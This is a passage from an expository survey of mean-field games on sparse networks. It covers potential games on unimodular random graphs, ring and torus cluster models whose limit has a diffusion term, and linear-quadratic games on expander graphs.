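The limit still has infinitely many players, whereas a mean-field game has one representative player. In a later paper, Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs*, recover a representative player for potential games. In these games, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's cost whenever that player alone changes its action. The potential of an infinite graph would normally be an infinite sum, so they average over the random root instead:

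Φ = E[ private cost of the root + ½ Σ (interaction cost on each of the root's links) ].

The factor ½ corrects for counting each link from both ends. The average makes sense because the root can represent all the players. It can do so because the limit graph is unimodular, which means that under any rule for sending amounts between vertices, the root sends as much as it receives on average.

Players whose surroundings look identical must take the same action. A 100 × 100 grid has 1,275 types of player, because players' surroundings depend on their distance from the edges. The infinite grid has only one type.

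Neuman and Tuschmann prove that any minimiser of Φ is a Nash equilibrium if each player's cost is convex in its own action. If Φ is convex, every equilibrium is also a minimiser. For a fixed rule that assigns actions to positions, the potentials of finite graphs converge to the potential of the limit graph. This convergence supports the definition of Φ but does not by itself prove that the equilibria converge. The results require bounded degrees, smooth costs and a convex set of actions, so they do not cover the epidemic game, which has only two actions.

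*Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2025) applies local limits to cooperative problems as well. Schmidt and Cui's model replaces the distribution over agents' states with a distribution over whole neighbourhoods.

### Few neighbours, but large clusters

Bounded degrees are less of a problem if, as in Caines and Huang's graphon games, each vertex holds a large population whose average hardly fluctuates. In *Mean Field Games: Large Sparse Network Limits and Laplexion Dynamics*, Huang and Caines (2026) study clusters on a ring, where each has two neighbours, and on a two-dimensional torus, where each has four. Agents have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. On a ring of N clusters with average states x₁, …, x_N, the neighbours add

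κN²·(xₖ₊₁ − 2xₖ + xₖ₋₁)

to the rate at which states in cluster k change, where κ is a constant.

As N grows, this term approaches κ times the second derivative of the average state with respect to position on the ring. For example, if the averages follow a sine wave around a ring of 100 clusters, the term at the peak is −39.47κ, and the limit is −39.48κ. The limit game therefore has a diffusion term, like the one that describes heat spreading along a wire. A graphon-like limit would lose this term, because on a large ring all links join nearly identical positions.

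Huang and Caines prove that the resulting decentralised policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε going to zero as the clusters grow in number and size. The essential factor N² strengthens the influence between neighbouring clusters as the ring grows, so the model suits populations whose behaviour varies gradually from place to place.

*Mean Field Games on Large Expander Graphs* (Zhang and Caines, 2026) studies sparse but well-connected graphs. Each agent in its linear-quadratic game responds to the average of a limited number of neighbours. Zhang and Caines prove that this averaging converges to a continuous operator on the labels and that the limit game has an equilibrium. The operator's spectral gap, which measures how quickly repeated averaging evens out differences, gives conditions under which the system is stable. For other parameter values, differences between parts of the network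 grow.
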